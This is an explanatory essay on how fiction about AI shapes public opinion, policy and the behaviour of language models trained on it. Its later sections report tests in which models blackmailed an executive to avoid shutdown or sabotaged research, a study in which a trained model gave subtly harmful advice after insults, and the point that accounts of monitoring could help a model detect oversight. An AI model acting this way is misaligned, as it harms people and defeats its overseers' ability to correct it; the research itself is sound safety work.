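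In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch all of either *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief befriends his care robot, or *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), a comedy about a man who claims to have built a time machine. The students answered questions right after the film and again about two weeks later.

Students who had seen the robot film had a clearer idea of what a care robot could do, by a full point on a five-point scale, and nearly all of this difference remained two weeks later. But they weren't significantly more willing to use one. The difference in willingness was 0.16 points at first and 0.12 later. With so few students, the experiment can't rule out a moderate initial effect in either direction, from a third of a point less willingness to two-thirds of a point more.

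Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect route. Students with a clearer idea of care robots tended to feel that the robots fitted their own lives, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. This account is reasonable, but only the first step comes from the random assignment. The later steps are correlations within the group, with the same weakness as the surveys. In an earlier experiment, Markus Appel and Martina Mara found that people who read a short story about a robot thought it less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it. Fiction can therefore make people more or less comfortable with a machine, depending on the story.

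Stories can also affect political attitudes that have nothing to do with technology. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments on dystopian fiction. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. They didn't lower people's trust in politics or their sense that they could influence it, the effects critics had worried about. Dystopias such as *The Hunger Games* are mostly about oppressive governments, so the experiments don't show that a film about a rogue AI makes people want to destroy computers.

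### Warnings and wording in 2026

The most recent experiment used factual articles instead of fiction. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI systems as if they were people changes how readers perceive AI. Critics have long blamed such language for misleading the public. The researchers recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and analysed the answers of 815 of them. Each person read seven or eight pages about AI and answered questions before and afterwards.

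Four groups read neutral explanations of language models or of recommendation systems, the programs that suggest what to watch or buy. The content was the same, but some groups read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the others read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

The wording made hardly any difference. Hou and colleagues compared 13 outcomes, such as who is responsible for harm and whether people could lose control of AI. When the results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will become as good as human teachers. Reading about "thinking" machines for an hour or less apparently doesn't change what people expect of them, though years of such reading might.

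A fifth group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, one of which compares the power of AI with that of nuclear weapons. Afterward, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report that the answers about AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. For safety testing, the figure was 37. These ratios, called Bayes factors, measure the strength of the evidence that opinions changed, not the size of the change.

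The result for loss of control, the fear behind many AI films, was inconclusive even in this group. The changes that did appear also call for caution, because for the warnings Hou and colleagues compared people only with their own earlier answers, not with a group that had read something else. They also asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, which may explain part of the change. The change in opinion about AI's effect on society is the firmer result, because people answered the same question both times.

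The experiment suggests that a text's substance matters more than whether it makes AI sound human. It can't show how the same warnings would have worked in a film, where the audience knows they are made up.

### Fright and dismissal

Some critics say AI films frighten people into opposing useful technology or fearing the wrong things. Others say the films make real dangers sound silly, because people dismiss a risk that sounds like the plot of *The Terminator*.

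There is little evidence that these stories cause widespread fear. Brewer and colleagues found no overall link between watching science fiction and opposing AI, and Young and Carpenter found an effect only among devoted fans. In the survey by Nader and colleagues, people who found AI on screen realistic were more optimistic than people who didn't. They were also less likely to think AI could take their jobs or watch them, which fits Hermann's worry about distraction better than it fits the complaint about fear. But the same doubts about cause apply here.

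There is even less direct evidence of dismissal. Vicsek and Pinter raise it as a possible consequence of what their students told them, but they didn't measure it. The students did place the frightening scenarios a century or more away, which makes those scenarios seem less urgent. A few had also become more positive about AI because they found the films too negative.

The killer robot experiment is some evidence against the idea that names from films make people dismiss a danger, as well as the idea that they frighten people. If such names made people take a danger less seriously, calling the weapons "killer robots" should have reduced opposition to them, and it didn't. However, people can easily think of reasons to oppose a weapon that decides whom to kill. They may be quicker to dismiss a danger they have never heard anyone explain, such as an AI that resists correction without hostility.

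Both complaints could also be true of different people. If a film frightened some viewers and led others to dismiss the danger, a survey could find no average effect. To separate these effects, researchers could give people the same warning with and without a picture of the Terminator and ask how serious they find the danger.

In an experiment described by Brewer and colleagues, Bingaman and others showed people pictures of either menacing machines such as Skynet or friendly robots, along with a text that presented AI as either progress or a danger. Support for AI was lowest among people who saw the menacing pictures with the text about danger. This suggests that a frightening picture reinforces a warning rather than discrediting it. But the researchers measured support for AI, and a person can oppose a technology without taking a particular risk seriously.

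Emilia Javorsky complained that early articles about the Future of Life Institute's work carried Terminator pictures. It matters to the institute whether those pictures attracted readers or put them off. Nobody compared the articles with others, so her complaint is good evidence of what the press printed but doesn't show what readers concluded.

The institute has responded by paying for different stories. According to Scientific American, it runs a competition for teams that imagine good futures with AI, and it helped set up a prize for television scripts about fair uses of the technology. The winning script is set in a town where AI serves everybody equally, until a murder upsets the residents.

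Expectations may have a more direct effect when people use AI. Scientific American describes research at the MIT Media Lab in which people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative started a hostile exchange, and the chatbot then behaved as they expected. If films create such expectations, they could spoil a conversation with a chatbot without changing anyone's opinion of AI policy.

### Reagan and *WarGames*

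Films can also reach governments directly, when people in office watch them. Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David, the presidential retreat, in June 1983. In the film, a teenager looking for video games dials into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game. The computer runs it as a nuclear war and nearly launches real missiles.

The journalist Fred Kaplan describes what happened next in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war. A few days later, at a White House meeting on nuclear arms, Reagan described the plot to officials and members of Congress, then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of the government's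 telecommunications and computers.

In Kaplan's account, *WarGames* prompted a question from Reagan, which led to a review and then a signed order. It is harder to say how much the film added. The computer scientist Willis Ware had warned in 1967 about break-ins to military computers, and the film's writers had consulted him. The film was therefore passing on an old expert warning, and the government might eventually have acted on that warning anyway.

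Reagan's order also dealt only with outsiders getting into computers, as the teenager does in *WarGames*. It did not address handing the missiles to a machine, as the military does in the film, so the film influenced policy on computer security rather than on AI.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

The story about Joe Biden is similar but weaker. The Associated Press reported in October 2023 that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Early in the film, a rogue AI called the Entity causes a submarine to sink. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who watched it with him, told the agency that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. On 30 October, Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful systems to share safety test results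 with the government.

Reed was in the room, so there is little reason to doubt that Biden saw the film and was struck by it. But Reed didn't say that it changed anything in the order, and his "if" leaves open that Biden was already worried. The White House had published its principles for AI a year earlier, and in July 2023, the month the film opened, it had obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. Reed also mentioned that real-world fake images and cloned voices had alarmed Biden. His account is evidence only of how the president felt, whereas Kaplan identifies a question that prompted officials to start work.

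### Killer robots and robot dogs

Politicians have also used fiction in their arguments. Nader and colleagues describe a case from New York, where the police acquired robot dogs from Boston Dynamics in 2020. The dogs reminded many residents of "Metalhead", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which similar machines hunt people, and City Council members made the same comparison when they denounced the police. The police ended the contract in April 2021. The council members' remarks are on public record, but people can object to robot police without having seen the episode, so its influence on the decision remains uncertain.

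For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter (2016) interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and attended key campaign events. She writes that scholars often claim popular culture affects world politics but rarely observe whether it does. She was examining the theory that fiction helps to constitute politics, meaning that it affects what people can recognise as a political issue. A story could do this without making anybody more afraid, so an opinion survey might miss it.

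The campaign used films. Carpenter's sources include a 2014 article on the campaign's website titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and another that Human Rights Watch published that year, "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Journalists did the same. When the United Nations discussed the weapons in May 2014, a *Wall Street Journal* blog ran the headline "Judgment Day for Killer Robots". "Judgment Day" is the name for the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films.

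Such references may have helped the campaign get attention from journalists and diplomats, but they don't seem to have created the public's opposition. When Young and Carpenter asked Americans to explain their views in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral, philosophical or military reasons for not wanting a machine to decide whom to kill.

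## What the stories do to AI models trained on them

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, including fiction about AI. Some researchers suspect that models learn bad behaviour from the fiction, much as the students in Budapest took their picture of a bad future from *The Terminator*.

### From text to behaviour

The idea has four steps.

1. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. To do this well, it has to learn how different kinds of characters talk and act.
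2. Some of these characters are AIs. They appear in novels and film summaries, but also in news articles and in research on how AI could go wrong.
3. In post-training, the later stage, developers train the model to answer as a helpful AI assistant.
4. In a situation that post-training didn't cover, the model may fall back on what the earlier text suggests an AI would do.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) is an early account of how fiction can shape a chatbot's behavior. Because love triangles are common in fiction, a chatbot with a suitable prompt will play the rejected lover. It can also play the rogue AI that attacks people to protect itself, a common character in science fiction. Researchers now use the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the broader worry that training a model on text about misbehaving AIs helps make it misbehave.

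AI models are trained on a lot of fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites a count by Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic*, who found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. The count doesn't show how many of the fiction books have an AI in them.

The training text also contains many examples of real chatbots, and *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that these chatbots are overwhelmingly well-behaved. A model could learn from them either that an AI assistant is polite and harmless or that it only pretends to be. Models that learned either lesson would behave identically during post-training, so developers would have no bad behaviour to correct.

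### Changing what a model reads

A proper test requires models that differ only in the text about AI in their training data. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four main models of this kind, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The first model learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed documents about AI and about hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000, roughly 9 percent of the text. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus extra documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, with the AIs behaving badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. These synthetic documents, written by other language models, made up about 1 percent of the training text and took the form of research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film summaries.

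The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which a model picks the bad action. The extra documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether the effect carries over to situations the documents didn't cover.

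| Training text | Covered situations | New situations | Covered situations, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The last column gives the scores when the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to new situations. Post-training cut the 36-point gap between the ordinary model and the one with good examples to 25 points.

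The evidence that bad examples do harm is less clear. A model that answered at random would score 50 percent, so 45 and 51 percent are both close to chance. The fall to 31 percent after removing text about AI is better evidence. So is the rise to 67 percent or more when the bad examples came only near the end of pretraining. But after post-training, the model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. When the bad examples came late, the score stayed above 40 percent after post-training.

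These models were too weak to do what the questions describe, so the score measures which action a model picks from a list. The post-training was also simpler than what the large companies use.

In a side experiment, the researchers used only old stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the documents in the main experiment. The documents resembled the test questions, while much of the stories' text was plot and scenery. A small model may also fail to apply a lesson from a gentle story to a dangerous situation. The fall from 45 to 9 percent is therefore evidence about text that describes AIs behaving well, and only weak evidence about novels.

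### The blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested sixteen models from several developers in invented workplaces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the best-known scenario. An AI monitoring the email of a company called Summit Bridge learns that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut the AI down and that he is having an affair.

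Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96 percent of the runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. The testers had given the models a goal, a threat and the means to remove it, so these figures don't measure how often models blackmail people in real use. Anthropic says it hasn't seen this happen outside tests.

The blog post *Claude is HAL* compares the results with *2001*. The comparison fits because HAL also learns from a private conversation that people plan to disconnect it, and then acts against them.

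### Anthropic's explanation

A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to explain the blackmail. They decided that the main cause was a gap in safety training, rather than Anthropic accidentally rewarding such behaviour or the behaviour spreading from training on other tasks. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model only talks, whereas in the blackmail test it reads and sends emails by itself.

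They argue that without guidance for such work, the model treats the scenario as the beginning of a dramatic story and continues it as an AI in that story would. Part of their evidence comes from a related test in which the AI has a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although it still misbehaved quite often under its own name. This suggests that the safety training had become attached to the character called Claude, but it doesn't show where the model's other ideas about AI came from.

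They then tried to change those ideas. They took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the values it wants Claude to have. A language model wrote the stories, which came to 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and weren't specifically about blackmail. After some ordinary chat training, the model misbehaved significantly less than one that hadn't been trained on the stories.

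Training on a larger collection, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, but this result doesn't show how much the stories contributed. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. Many of these stories showed an AI staying calm in a difficult conversation or setting reasonable limits. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this mattered, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

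The researchers' most efficient remedy used 3 million tokens of chats rather than fiction. In these chats, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. They worked as well as 85 million tokens of practice scenarios that resembled the tests. Including the AI's reasons also helped. Training on examples in which the AI merely declined to misbehave reduced misbehaviour from 22 to 15 percent, while examples that also discussed its values reduced it to 3 percent. Stories may help for the same reason, because a narrator can explain why a character refuses to do something. Asimov's engineers, by contrast, install the Three Laws without having to persuade the robot.

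Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for general readers, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on a blackmail test. This is less impressive for Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic trained it on scenarios much like the test. Anthropic also trained Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios. It came close to zero but misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

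### What the headlines added

The press mostly reported that science fiction had corrupted Claude. Examples include Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) and Leistner's equally definite *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* at Euronews.

Anthropic partly invited this by writing on X that the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ...". Such text includes fiction, but also forum posts, journalism and safety research. Anthropic admitted the gap in its safety training in the next sentence of the statement, which Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* also quotes: its post-training had made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

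The technical post says only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. Kutasov and colleagues added good stories, but they didn't remove bad ones to see whether the blackmail stopped, or compare fiction with other writing about AI. Adding good stories could help even if bad ones didn't cause the blackmail. Tice and colleagues did remove text from the training data, but for much smaller models, and they removed most writing about AI rather than just the fiction.

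The model's own explanations suggest another possible cause. In one example, Claude has the goal of serving American interests and reasons that it can't do so if it is decommissioned, so it decides to use the affair. This is instrumental convergence, and a capable planner might reason the same way without having read about HAL. But the reasons a model writes down aren't always what produced its behaviour.

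*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, objects to describing models as if they had beliefs and goals, and calls them "role play machines". The Next Web replies, in effect, that Kyle receives the same blackmail letter whether or not the AI is playing a part. That is true, but the difference matters for prevention. Training on better stories should help if a model is copying a character, but it may help less if the model has worked out that blackmail serves its goal.

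The Next Web considers Anthropic's explanation plausible but doubts that it is complete. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who has written about the problem, was more cautious. He called self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, which appeared before Anthropic's post.

### Stories without any AI in them

A story may affect a model even if no machines appear in it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking other people for advice. In 100 of them, someone insults a helpful adviser, who then gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. Without the 100 stories, the rate after an insult was under 1 percent.

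A further experiment tested which characters a model copies. In some stories, helpful people suddenly mention bees when somebody tells them not to do something, while dismissive people mention crows. The trained model mostly picked up the habit of mentioning bees. Models seem to copy the characters who most resemble the assistant they already play.

The researchers used small, concentrated sets of stories after pretraining, so the effect could be much weaker when such stories are scattered through a vast amount of other text. If the effect still occurs then, the Terminator may be a fairly harmless influence because it is nothing like a chatbot. HAL is a more worrying example because it is courteous, competent and helpful until the crew threaten to disconnect it.

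### Whether writers should change what they write

Even if stories about bad machines make real ones worse, it would be odd to hold novelists responsible when nobody asked them whether their books could be used for training. IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil because that is how AIs are portrayed in science fiction* mentions that in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle a lawsuit by authors who said that it had trained its models on their work without permission or payment.

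People who write about AI risk disagree about whether writing about misaligned AI makes it more likely. Some readers told the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that its scenario about misaligned AI could help to cause what it describes. The group rejects this in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. One commenter on Turner's *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) doubts that self-censorship could make a difference among trillions of tokens. Another expects people to use the theory as an easy way to mock anyone who warns about AI. A third thinks sites that discuss misaligned AI have a duty to keep programs that collect training data off those pages.

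The best argument for restraint is that the harm is possible and some precautions are easy. A website can ask programs that collect training data to stay away without deleting anything, though they may ignore the request. Writers could also create more good machines like Klara, Tex and Murderbot without giving up characters like HAL. That would also help with the shortage of hopeful futures.

The argument against asking writers to drop their villains is stronger. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding good examples had a far larger effect than removing text about AI. Many of those examples show an AI considering a bad action and rejecting it, which stories without temptation could not do. Developers can also produce millions of good examples and decide when a model reads them, whereas a novelist who gives up a plot removes only one book from a very large number. And if *Story Imprinting*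 is right, writers would have to be careful with spiteful human characters too, which would rule out much of fiction.

There is a stronger case for keeping some technical writing out of training data than for keeping novels out. Tice and colleagues note that detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model tell when it is being monitored. Such an account can do harm even if every AI in it behaves well, because the risk comes from the information rather than from the AIs' example.
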